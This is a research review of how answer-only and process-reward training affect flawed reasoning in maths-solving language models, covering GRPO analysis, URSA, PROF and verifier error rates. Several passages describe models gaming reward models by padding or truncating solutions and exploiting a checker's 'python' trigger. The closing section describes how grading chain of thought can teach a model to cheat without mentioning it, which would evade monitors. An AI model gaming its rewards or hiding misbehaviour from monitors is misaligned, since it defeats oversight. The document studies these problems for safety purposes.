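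One of the paper's examples shows how the type of flaw can change while the share stays about the same. A point goes through the same three-part move (a reflection, a shift and another reflection) six times and ends at (−7, −1). The question asks where it started. The answer-only model undid six parts instead of six moves. It still got the right answer, (−7, −1), because six parts make two full moves, and two full moves return any point to where it was. With seven moves, its method would have given (7, −1) instead of (7, 3).

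The rubric-trained model solved the problem correctly by using the fact that two moves cancel out. It then checked its answer by following the point through all six moves and wrote (7, 1) for one position that should have been (7, 3). Both solutions count as false positives, although the second contains a complete and valid argument. The rubric-trained model writes longer solutions with more checks, so it has more chances to make harmless errors. If errors that don't affect the answer weren't counted, its false-positive share would probably have fallen further.

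A model may write fewer Miracle Steps without recalling fewer answers. The reward depends on what the model writes, so a model could still start from a remembered answer and learn to write a convincing derivation of it. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the link between Miracle Steps and memorisation remains indirect. Testing the rubric-trained model on problems with altered numbers would help, because a derivation written to fit a remembered answer should then reach the wrong result.

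## Does training on final answers alone reinforce flawed reasoning?

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that training on final answers alone usually discourages flawed reasoning. An answer-only reward gives a false-positive solution the same score as a sound one, but flawed reasoning reaches the right answer less often. It therefore earns less reward on average, and training should make it rarer. They support this with a proof and with tests on competition problems.

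### Giving credit only for sound solutions

The tests start from a puzzle about pass@K, which counts a problem as solved if any of K sampled answers is correct. A model rewarded only for correct final answers beats its base model (the same model before this training) when K is 1, but as K grows, the base model catches up and sometimes overtakes it. One explanation is that the training adds no new reasoning and only helps the model find its existing solutions in fewer samples. Wen and colleagues suspected that the base model was getting credit for lucky answers, which become more likely as K grows.

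They therefore introduced CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for "chain of thought"). Like the "verified" pass@1024 that Yuan and colleagues used, it counts a problem as solved only if at least one of the K solutions has both the right answer and sound reasoning. If the model writes G solutions and D of them pass both checks, CoT-Pass@K is 1 − C(G − D, K)/C(G, K), where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. Pass@K uses the same formula, but D is the number of solutions with the right answer.

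For example, suppose two of eight solutions reach the right answer, one by a careful derivation and the other by cancelling the 6s. Pass@4 is then 1 − 15/70, or 79%, while CoT-Pass@4 is 1 − 35/70, or 50%.

DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, judged each solution three times. The researchers prompted it to look for missing steps and for errors in calculation, logic and concepts, even if the final answer was right. They report results for three rules, which accept a solution if at least one, at least two or all three verdicts are favourable.

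The study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version that another team had trained with answer-only rewards on 17,000 mathematics problems. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the trained model scored clearly higher on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 problems, which came out too late to be in the base model's training data. On MATH-500 and the 2023 AMC, the gap was small because the base model also found sound solutions within a few attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics problems, whereas its training had covered only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

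Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) later published a revised version under the same title, with a less favourable result. They took a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions and trained it further on final answers alone. Its accuracy on mathematics problems improved with one attempt, but it had no clear lead over the starting model at large K, even in CoT-Pass@K. They suspect the model had already learned most of what this training could teach it.

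One of the base model's lucky answers was to a problem about rhombuses whose corners lie on the hyperbola x²/20 − y²/24 = 1 and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The task was to find the greatest number less than BD² for every such rhombus, where BD is a diagonal. The model assumed the rhombus was a square, which would make BD² equal to 960. It then placed a corner at (a/2, a/2), where a is the length of the diagonal, but that point is √2 times too far from the origin. This second mistake halved the result to the right answer, 480.

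The verifier rejected this solution, and the researchers agreed. They mostly checked cases of this kind, in which the base model reached a few right answers and the verifier rejected them all. Such checks can reveal false alarms, but not flaws that the verifier missed in the trained model's solutions. Wen and colleagues mention another interpretation, that the model learned to write solutions in which this verifier finds no error. That seems unlikely to explain most of the gap, because the training reward didn't depend on the verifier.

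The treatment of missing steps is a bigger concern. The base model's rhombus solution is only a few lines long. If its solutions are generally shorter than the trained model's, part of the gap may come from differences in how much the models write down.

### Why flawed reasoning loses out on average

The proof is about Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used to train R1. GRPO compares solutions to the same problem, as in the earlier examples, but also divides each advantage by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards.

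Let p be the share of samples with sound reasoning. Sound reasoning gives the right answer with probability a, and flawed reasoning does so with probability b. The average reward is then

μ = pa + (1 − p)b.

Sound solutions earn a on average, which differs from μ by (1 − p)(a − b). Flawed solutions earn b on average, which differs from μ by −p(a − b). After division by σ, the mean advantages are

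- **Sound reasoning:** (1 − p)(a − b)/σ
- **Flawed reasoning:** −p(a − b)/σ

Because each reward is 0 or 1, σ is √(μ(1 − μ)). The proof assumes that a is greater than b and that the group of samples is large and contains both right and wrong answers. The mean advantage is then positive for sound reasoning and negative for flawed reasoning.

With p = 0.5, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, the average reward is 0.6 and σ is about 0.49. The mean advantages are +0.61 and −0.61, but individual solutions get the following:

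| Reasoning | Final answer | Share of samples | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | 45% | +0.82 |
| Sound | Wrong | 5% | −1.22 |
| Flawed | Right | 15% | +0.82 |
| Flawed | Wrong | 35% | −1.22 |

Training therefore reinforces every false-positive solution as strongly as a sound solution with the right answer. Flawed reasoning has a negative average only because most flawed solutions reach a wrong answer. In this example, the false-positive share is 15/60, or 25%. If training raised p to 0.8 and left a and b unchanged, the share would fall to about 8%.

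Sound reasoning can be more likely than flawed reasoning to reach the right answer (a > b) even on hard problems where flawed reasoning produces most of the right answers. If sound reasoning always gives the right answer, then b = sA/(1 − (1 − s)A), where A is the model's answer accuracy and s is the false-positive share, the fraction of right answers reached through flawed reasoning. ProcessBench reports a share of 51.8% on Omni-MATH. For a model that answers half of such problems correctly, b would be about 0.34, so training would still disfavor flawed reasoning on average.

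### How a shortcut can still win

If b is greater than a, the signs reverse. With p = 0.5, a = 0.3 and b = 0.6, the mean advantage is −0.30 for sound reasoning and +0.30 for flawed reasoning. But b can hardly be greater than a if "sound" means a correct and complete argument, because such an argument nearly always leads to the right answer.

Training on final answers alone could reinforce flawed reasoning when a model can either derive an answer or recall it. On a hard problem whose answer is easier to recall than to derive, attempted derivations might be right 30% of the time and recall 60%. Training would then favour recall, even though every derivation without a mistake gives the right answer.

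The formula works for any division of the solutions into two groups. Wen and colleagues apply it to long and short solutions to explain why solutions get longer during training. It can also be used to compare solutions that use a shortcut with all the others.

Suppose the flawed half of the samples in the table consists of two kinds. A shortcut accounts for 12.5% of all samples and gives the right answer 90% of the time. Careless attempts account for the other 37.5% and give the right answer 10% of the time. Together they still succeed 30% of the time, so the mean advantage of flawed reasoning is still −0.61. But the shortcut has a mean advantage of +0.61, the same as sound reasoning, so on average training penalizes only the careless attempts.

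Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may fail if a base model has a bias or false belief that happens to lead to right answers. They suspect that reinforcing such flaws is why DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, wrote solutions that were hard to read and mixed languages.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model how noisy rewards affect training over many updates. They describe a checker by J, the rate at which it accepts good solutions minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones. If "good" means soundly reasoned, an answer check has J = a − b. In their model, good and bad solutions differ in mean advantage by J/σ, which is also the difference between the two formulas above. When J is positive, bad solutions die out, and when it is negative, they take over. In the model's basic form, checker errors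 that leave J positive slow training but don't change where it ends.

This offers little reassurance about answer checks, because their mistakes about reasoning are systematic. An answer check accepts the same lucky method every time, whereas Rad and colleagues flipped rewards at random in their experiments training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python. In their equations, a method that the checker always accepts behaves like a correct one, whether or not it is sound. Among these methods, the one most common at the start eventually displaces the others, because the model samples it more often and so reinforces it more.

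Suppose a model has five sound methods, each used in 10% of its solutions, and one flawed shortcut used in 20%. All six always give the right answer, and the remaining 30% of solutions are wrong. Here a is 1 and b is 0.4, so the condition in Wen and colleagues' proof holds. Under the equations, however, the shortcut would eventually displace all five sound methods. Their conclusion that the share of sound reasoning rises steadily therefore doesn't follow from the average advantages alone.

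The example is only an illustration, because the equations treat each problem separately. A real model uses the same method on many problems, so the method's success across the training set matters. Cancelling digits rarely works, so training should discourage it. Setting all the variables equal, as o4-mini did, gives the right constant in many inequality problems, so it could earn rewards throughout a training set.

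*Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, draws a similar distinction. Random errors by the checker mostly slow learning, while errors that the policy model can learn to trigger can stop or reverse it. In one set of arithmetic experiments it covers, the harm depended on how much extra reward the triggering output earned and how often the model initially produced it. A checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python" reduced accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

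A false-positive solution is a milder case than the "python" trigger because it must still reach the right answer. The model can therefore learn bad reasoning from it without losing accuracy on the training problems. According to the review, existing theory covers random errors but not yet errors that a model can exploit under GRPO.

### The flawed reasoning that remained after training

Wen and colleagues also repeated the training of Qwen2.5-32B and used their verifier to judge solutions during training. The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning began to fall within the first 20 training steps and kept falling. On hard training questions, answer accuracy and the share of correct answers with sound reasoning both rose, but accuracy rose faster.

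After 400 steps, the model answered most of the training questions correctly nearly every time. Wen and colleagues report that the median share of right answers with flawed reasoning on these questions was still about 30%. The verifier may have wrongly flagged some of these answers, but the figure is plausible, since people found a somewhat higher share of flawed reasoning among right answers from the answer-only model that Yuan and colleagues trained.

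Further training on final answers can do little to fix these flaws, because when every solution to a problem has the right answer, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. Even at 98% accuracy, about 72% of groups of 16 solutions would contain no wrong answer.

On these questions b must have ended up high, although Wen and colleagues expected it to fall during training as the model lost its misleading habits. With a false-positive share of 30% and an accuracy of 98%, the earlier formula gives b of about 0.94. Training had removed most of the flawed reasoning that led to wrong answers, and the flawed reasoning that remained nearly always led to the right one. This may not be true of harder questions, on which the model still made many mistakes.

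To test how useful the solutions were as training data, they also fine-tuned fresh copies of the base model on solutions from different stages of training, then tested the copies on AIME. Copies trained on later solutions generally got more answers right, even if the verifier had found errors in those solutions. The later flawed solutions may have been mostly valid arguments with small slips. However, the test measured only final answers, so training on a shortcut that often works could also have raised scores.

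### Reasoning that the answer does not depend on

The main evidence on the other side is about whether a model uses the reasoning it writes. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) introduces two measures. Both start at 0, and higher is better.

**Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR)** measures how much the answer depends on the written reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off at successive points, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability of its original answer. They compare each probability with the one after the full reasoning, using a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and average the results. CIR is near zero if the model had settled on its answer before writing any reasoning. It is also low if the model finds the answer early and spends the rest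 of the solution checking it.

**Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR)** measures whether another model can get the answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers delete the answer from the text and ask GPT-4o-mini to follow the reasoning, once with the question and once without it. The score is 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

They trained three Qwen2.5 models (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection that includes puzzles, arithmetic, geometry and text manipulation. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. Because each measure fell on fewer than half the tasks, the results support the title's claim that outcome rewards "do not guarantee" good reasoning, but not a claim that they generally make it worse.

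On many tasks, the model didn't seem to need the reasoning. Yu and colleagues also trained it to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the version trained without reasoning was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average. Where either measure had ended high, training with reasoning was about 18 points better. In an extreme case, the Llama model's entire reasoning for a number puzzle was "reasoning process here", which it had copied from the prompt's description of the format.

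Tasks where the model's reasoning scored low before training usually scored low afterwards too. The rank correlation between scores before and after training was 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. This fits the idea that answer-only training amplifies habits a model already has.

Yu and colleagues' results on competition mathematics are closer to those of Wen and colleagues. On the hardest level of MATH, answer-only training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model has to write better intermediate reasoning to solve such problems.

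They also fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini before the answer-only training, using eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero. With 64 examples, SR reached about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1 without any, and accuracy also improved. Adding CIR or SR to the reward raised both measures without lowering final accuracy. Wen and colleagues likewise say that a base model often needs fine-tuning on good reasoning before answer-only training.

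### What each study means by good reasoning

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. CoT-Pass@K depends on whether the steps are valid, while CIR and SR can both be high for an invalid argument. The likely results for four solutions with right answers are:

| Solution | Valid steps | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A derivation that the model needed to find the answer | Yes | High | High |
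| A valid derivation written to fit a remembered answer | Yes | Low | High |
| The cancelled 6s, if the model found 1/4 that way | No | High | High |
| Placeholder text followed by the answer | No | Low | Low |

A step verifier should accept the second solution and reject the third, so low CIR is not evidence of a false-positive solution. Low CIR matters more to someone who reads the reasoning to learn how the model reached its answer. Low SR is closer to the missing justification that ProcessBench counts as an error, but a valid solution can also have low SR just because it didn't restate the question.

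The type of problem explains much of the remaining disagreement. On AIME, a model rarely finds the answer in one attempt without working it out, so better reasoning earns more reward. On many ReasoningGym tasks, a small model can learn to produce the answer directly, so its reward doesn't depend on writing useful steps. Whether a flawed method spreads should likewise depend on how often it gives the correct answer on the training problems, but neither study measured this.

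The verifiers are a weaker point in both studies. Wen and colleagues used a model to look for errors but give no error rate for it on the trained model's solutions. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini gave nearly the same SR scores as GPT-4o-mini, which shows that the scores are consistent but not that the reasoning is valid. PRIME's answer-only baseline can't show whether this training reinforces flawed reasoning either, because its team scored only final answers.

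A more direct test would apply the blind human marking suggested for PRIME to one model's solutions before and after answer-only training. If the markers also recorded the method used in each solution, researchers could tell whether a particular shortcut had become more common while the overall share of false positives fell.

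## Adding step verifier scores to the training reward

A reward based only on the final answer is the same whether a correct answer came from careful reasoning or luck, so developers have tried adding a step verifier's scores to the training reward. How much this helps depends on how many solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning the verifier accepts, and how many sound solutions it rejects.

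### What an imperfect verifier lets through

Suppose a developer rewards only the right-answer solutions that the verifier accepts. Let f be the false-positive share beforehand, d the share of false-positive solutions that the verifier rejects, and s the share of sound solutions that it accepts. The flawed share among the rewarded solutions is then

f(1 − d) / [f(1 − d) + (1 − f)s].

Suppose f = 0.3, d = 0.5 and s = 0.85, which are made-up values. Out of 100 solutions with right answers, 30 are flawed and 70 are sound. The verifier accepts 15 of the flawed solutions and about 60 of the sound ones, so 20% of the rewarded solutions are flawed. The other 15% of the sound solutions go unrewarded.

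Catching half of the flawed solutions therefore lowers their share only from 30% to 20%. To lower it to 5% with the same s, the verifier would have to catch about 90% of them. The share falls only if the verifier rejects a larger fraction of the flawed solutions than of the sound ones, so rejecting half of each would leave it at 30%.

A flawed share of 30% would fall to about 15% at the rates *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* reports for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (d = 0.678 and s = 0.793). If every flaw were a missing step, the share would fall only to about 22%.

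### Rewarding the scores directly

The simplest way to use a PRM in training is to add its scores to the answer reward. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) describes two attempts to do this while developing URSA, a method for training models on mathematics problems with diagrams and charts. In one version, a solution's reward was the answer reward plus the average of its step scores. In the other, each step also got its own reward. Models trained with either version answered fewer of 500 test problems correctly than a model trained with the answer reward alone, and their solutions became shorter, with fewer steps.

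In one problem, angles AOB, BOC and COD are in the ratio 2:3:4, the rays OM and ON bisect AOB and COD, and angle MON is 84°. The model described all this correctly, then took 2/9 of 84° and gave AOB as about 18.7°. But MON includes all of BOC and only half of each outer angle, or 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 parts, so AOB is 2/6 of 84°, which is 28°. Most of the model's steps restate the problem, which is an easy way to get good step scores.

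The researchers trace the shortening to the PRM's training labels. Most of its training solutions had wrong answers, and the steps after an error rarely lead to a right answer. The PRM therefore learned to score late steps low, so the policy model learned to stop early.

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) added average step scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to the answer reward. Their model's solutions kept getting longer, with wordy and repetitive steps, and its accuracy fell below that of a model trained on the answer reward alone.

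Averaging the step scores can explain both results. If a PRM scores four steps 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.50, the average is 0.74, but stopping after two steps raises it to 0.93. If a PRM gives high scores to any harmless step, padding works better. The solution with the cancelled 6s averages 0.65, and adding five trivial steps scored 0.95 each would raise the average to 0.84 without fixing the error.

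### URSA: a lower reward after a sharp drop

URSA's final design checks for sudden drops in the step scores, not for low scores. It measures each drop between neighbouring steps as a fraction of the earlier score. A solution with the right answer gets a reward of 1 if no drop reaches 30%, and 0.5 otherwise. A solution with a wrong answer always gets 0.

In the fraction solution, the score falls from 0.95 to 0.10, a drop of 89%, so the reward is 0.5. Padding the solution would not restore the lost 0.5. A gradual decline doesn't trigger the penalty, though. For example, scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.42 never drop by more than 24% from one step to the next.

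Whether the penalty discourages a flawed solution depends on the other solutions to the same problem. For three groups of eight solutions, the table shows the advantages before GRPO divides them by the standard deviation, assuming the PRM flags only the flawed solution.

| Solutions in the group | Average reward | Advantage, sound | Advantage, flawed with right answer | Advantage, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
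| 1 sound, 1 flawed, 6 wrong | 0.19 | +0.81 | +0.31 | −0.19 |
| 5 sound, 1 flawed, 2 wrong | 0.69 | +0.31 | −0.19 | −0.69 |
| 7 sound, 1 flawed | 0.94 | +0.06 | −0.44 | – |

Training discourages the flawed solution only when the average reward is above 0.5. On a hard problem, as in the top row, training still reinforces cancelling the 6s, though less than it reinforces the careful derivation. The penalty is most useful on problems that the model always answers correctly, where an answer-only reward provides no training signal.

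URSA's 8-billion-parameter model improved from an average of 54.7 to 58.2 across six benchmarks. The paper reports a relative gain of 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for answer-only training on the same data. The size of the penalty mattered, since removing the whole reward after a drop gave an average of about 56, roughly the same as answer-only training. PRIME's combined reward also gives nothing for flawed reasoning, yet it did better than an answer-only reward. PRIME's verifier was much larger and was given the reference answer, so its rejections were probably more reliable.

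The evidence that a drop marks a real error is also indirect. The researchers measured how often solutions with a drop had wrong answers, and found that the rate stayed stable during training. But the penalty applies only to solutions with right answers, and this check gives no information about those.

The PRM's training labels are another reason for doubt. The researchers marked every step as correct in about 180,000 solutions with right answers, so any false-positive solutions among them trained the PRM to score errors as correct. In solutions with wrong answers, they labeled a step potentially correct if any of 16 continuations from it reached the right answer. If each continuation from a wrong step had a 10% chance of doing so, the step would be labeled potentially correct 81% of the time.

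One of the paper's examples shows why a working verifier would be valuable. In triangle ABC, the angle at A is 58°, the bisectors of the angles at B and C meet at F, and the problem asks for angle BFC. The angles at B and C add up to 122°, so their halves add up to 61°, and BFC is 180° − 61° = 119°. The flawed solution uses 122° as the angle at C alone, halves it, and gets the same answer. This mistake gives the right answer in every triangle, so checking only the final answer would always reward it. The paper presents the solution as one that URSA's penalty should discourage, but doesn't report how many such solutions the trained model still writes.

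### PROF: choosing which solutions to train on

Ye and colleagues kept step scores out of the reward altogether. Their method, PROF (Process Consistency Filter), uses a PRM to decide which solutions the policy model learns from. In the main experiments, it works as follows:

1. The policy model writes eight solutions to a problem, and a program checks the final answers.
2. The PRM scores every step, and the algorithm averages the scores for each solution. It subtracts a large penalty from solutions that have only one step or at least 30.
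3. The algorithm separates right answers from wrong ones and keeps four solutions in total, as close to two of each as possible.
4. Among the right answers, it keeps those with the highest averages. Among the wrong answers, it chooses at random (PROF-POS) or uses the step scores again (PROF-BOTH).
5. GRPO trains the policy model on these four solutions with an answer-only reward.

According to the paper's text, PROF-BOTH keeps wrong answers with low step scores, but the printed algorithm would keep those with high scores. It is unclear which rule produced the results.

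If the PRM underrates a sound solution, discarding that solution does less harm than penalising it. The model misses a chance to learn from it, but training doesn't push the model away from it. Padding also brings less benefit than with a direct reward, because a right answer earns the same reward however high its step scores are.

However, the filter has little effect on hard problems. If only two of eight solutions have the right answer, PROF keeps both. The careful derivation and the solution that cancels the 6s would then receive equal reinforcement, as they do without the filter. PROF is therefore least able to remove false-positive solutions on hard problems, where they are most common.

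Averaging the scores also weakens the filter, because one bad step in a long solution barely lowers the average. When Ye and colleagues ranked solutions by their lowest-scoring step instead, the model averaged 50.9% on five benchmarks, compared with 51.7% for the mean. They see the mean's lower sensitivity to a single bad score as an advantage. That may be true for right answers, but the filter has to detect a single bad step in a false-positive solution. They did not compare how many flawed solutions the two rules remove.

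#### How many flawed solutions the filter removes

To test whether PROF removes flawed reasoning, Ye and colleagues took a sample of 2,000 solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model they were about to train, and had Anthropic's Claude judge solutions from it. Claude found flaws in 26.28% of the solutions with right answers. When PROF discarded the lower-scoring half of the solutions with right answers, it removed 65.88% of the flawed ones.

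Discarding half of the solutions at random would have removed about 50% of the flawed ones. By these figures, the filter also threw out about 44% of the sound solutions. In the selection formula, f is 0.26, d is 0.66 and s is 0.56, so the flawed share falls from 26% to about 18%, a much smaller improvement than one might expect from the 65.88% figure.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 found flawed reasoning behind 8% of the correct answers from the trained GRPO model and 6% of those from the trained PROF model. The paper doesn't report how many solutions Claude checked. Even with 1,000 solutions from each model, a two-point difference could be due to chance. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's verdicts are approximate and can't replace careful human judgement.

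If these shares are comparable with the 26% before training, answer-only training removed most of the flawed reasoning by itself, as Wen and colleagues' argument predicts. The shares may not be comparable, because the later audit used test problems and the paper doesn't specify which problems the earlier audit used.

The evidence that DeepMind's ORM-guided training and the rubric reward made right answers less often flawed was similarly uncertain.

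Ye and colleagues also compared the two trained models' solutions to problems that both had answered correctly. They sampled eight continuations from each step and found that 9% to 37% more of them reached the right answer with PROF, depending on the benchmark. Monte Carlo labels also estimate how often continuations reach the right answer, so a high rate doesn't show that a step is valid.

#### What happened to accuracy

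The main results are average percentages of right answers on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model before training | Answer only | Answer plus step scores | PROF-POS | PROF-BOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

Adding the step scores to the reward gave the worst results for every model, while PROF-POS always beat answer-only training. Its lead with the 7B model is uncertain because the paper reports almost the same five benchmark scores for a different variant of the filter, and one set may be a copying error.

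PROF had an advantage in the main comparison because it sampled eight solutions per problem, while the answer-only run sampled four. But PROF still did better when Ye and colleagues compared the two at equal total compute, counting sampling, training and running the PRM. Filtering solutions at random was only slightly better than answer-only training, so the PRM's scores contribute to PROF's improvement.

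It is less clear that the step scores help by catching false-positive solutions. When the researchers replaced Qwen's PRM with Skywork-PRM-1.5B, the 7B model still averaged 51.0% with PROF-POS and 50.5% with PROF-BOTH. The Skywork PRM had located only 18% of the errors in ProcessBench's false-positive solutions, compared with 56% for Qwen's. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that PROF is robust to a weaker PRM. But if a PRM that misses so many errors works nearly as well, much of the gain may come from something else, such as a preference for clearer or more detailed solutions. A PRM can rank whole solutions well even if it locates errors poorly, so only an audit of the solutions the Skywork PRM kept would settle this.

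### Step rewards in a 0.5B model

Direct step rewards don't always lower accuracy. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on GSM8K's school math problems. A program, not a PRM, compared the model's steps with the calculations in the reference solution. The step reward was the fraction that matched, minus a penalty if the solution had more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference.

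| Reward | Right answers (1,319 problems) | Valid reasoning (45 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.75% | 40% |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.30% | not reported |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.40% | not reported |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.10% | 60% |
| Steps only | 63.73% | 22% |

Final-answer accuracy was ten points higher with the steps-only reward than with the answer-only reward. This may be partly because the steps-only reward, like the rubric reward, can give partial credit for wrong answers, and a small model often gets every answer to a problem wrong.

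Rewarding steps did not clearly improve the reasoning. After steps-only training, 22% of the solutions were valid, compared with 40% after answer-only training, which is the opposite of what is claimed in the abstract. That is about 10 and 18 solutions out of 45, so the difference could be due to chance. These percentages include solutions with wrong answers, so they are not false-positive shares. The steps-only model also wrote the longest solutions, often with repeated or contradictory steps.

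Checking a solution's calculations against reference calculations can also miss a false-positive solution. In DeepMind's bread problem, correct calculations give 65 and then 55, and the flawed solution reached the same two numbers. A program that compares only the results would give that solution full marks.

Palandye and colleagues ran each condition once and caution that the ten-point gap is suggestive but not statistically confirmed. The result comes from a 0.5-billion-parameter model on school problems, so it is also weak evidence about larger models on competition problems, where reference calculations are harder to match because there are more ways to reach the answer.

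### What a policy model learns from fixed blind spots

The selection formula treats d as a constant, but d changes as the policy model learns. Suppose 70% of right answers are sound, 15% contain a flaw the verifier always catches, and 15% contain one it never catches. At first, d is 0.5. If the verifier accepts all the sound solutions, 18% of the rewarded solutions are flawed. Once training has eliminated the flaw the verifier catches, only the other remains, and d falls to zero. More training with the same verifier can't select against that flaw. If d had stayed at 0.5, a second round would have cut the flawed share of rewarded solutions to about 10%.

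The flaw that the verifier misses can even become more common. For example, a model might write eight solutions to one problem: two sound, two with the flaw that the verifier catches, two with the flaw that it misses, and two with wrong answers. With an answer-only reward, the average is 0.75 and every right answer has an advantage of +0.25. If the verifier withholds the reward from solutions with the flaw it catches, the average falls to 0.5, and the advantage doubles to +0.5 for both the sound solutions and those with the missed flaw. Because both get the same increase, the verifier doesn't help the sound solutions displace the flawed ones. Under Rad and colleagues' equations, whichever of these two methods was more common at the start would eventually take over.

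Stronger filtering makes this problem worse, because the solutions a PRM scores highest include the ones it overrates most. Ye and colleagues varied the number of solutions PROF sampled from 4 to 16 and kept four each time. Accuracy rose and then fell, and they attribute the fall to the policy model exploiting the PRM. PROF-POS maintained its accuracy at larger sample counts than PROF-BOTH did, probably because it uses the PRM's scores only on solutions with correct answers.

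Retraining the verifier on the policy model's latest solutions would help only if the new labels come from a person or model that can detect the flaws the verifier missed, so Monte Carlo labels would not be enough.

The policy model can also learn to leave out doubtful steps. For example, it could write 16/64 = 1/4 without mentioning cancelling the 6s. A verifier should accept this equation because it is true and easy to check. The model may still have found the answer by cancelling the 6s, but nobody could tell from the solution.

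### Whether rewarding visible reasoning makes it less informative

One objection to grading a model's reasoning at all is that doing so may make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Developers can have another model check the chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes this as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, but reports a worry among researchers that changes in training could undermine it. If the reward depends on the chain of thought, a model can increase its reward by changing what it writes there without changing what it does. For example, a grader that penalises any mention of cheating may teach the model to cheat without mentioning it.

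*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published by OpenAI in September 2026, gives guidelines for training the company's most advanced models. One of them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to evade monitoring. OpenAI also says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it tests how well monitors can read a model's reasoning, both during training and before deployment.

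It is uncertain how much harm such grading does in practice. OpenAI discovered that graders had accidentally seen the chain of thought during some of the training of its recent models, and presented evidence that this had not damaged monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. But accidental access is a weaker test than training with a step verifier, because the verifier's score depends directly on the written reasoning.

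PROF keeps step scores out of the reward, but the objection still applies because the PRM's scores determine which correct answers training reinforces. The policy model can therefore learn to write whatever the PRM scores highly. Ye and colleagues argue that their method makes reasoning more faithful, which usually means closer to how the model reached its answer. But their audits checked only whether the steps were valid, and a valid derivation written to fit a remembered answer would pass them.

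For mathematics, a developer can partly answer the objection by having the model write a separate final solution after its chain of thought. The step verifier would grade only the final solution, leaving the chain of thought ungraded for monitors to read. URSA and PROF don't separate the two, since their PRMs score all the reasoning the model writes. Even with the separation, habits learned from the graded solution could carry over to the chain of thought, because the same model writes both. A developer could test for this by planting misbehaviour in some tasks and comparing how often monitors detect it before and after training.
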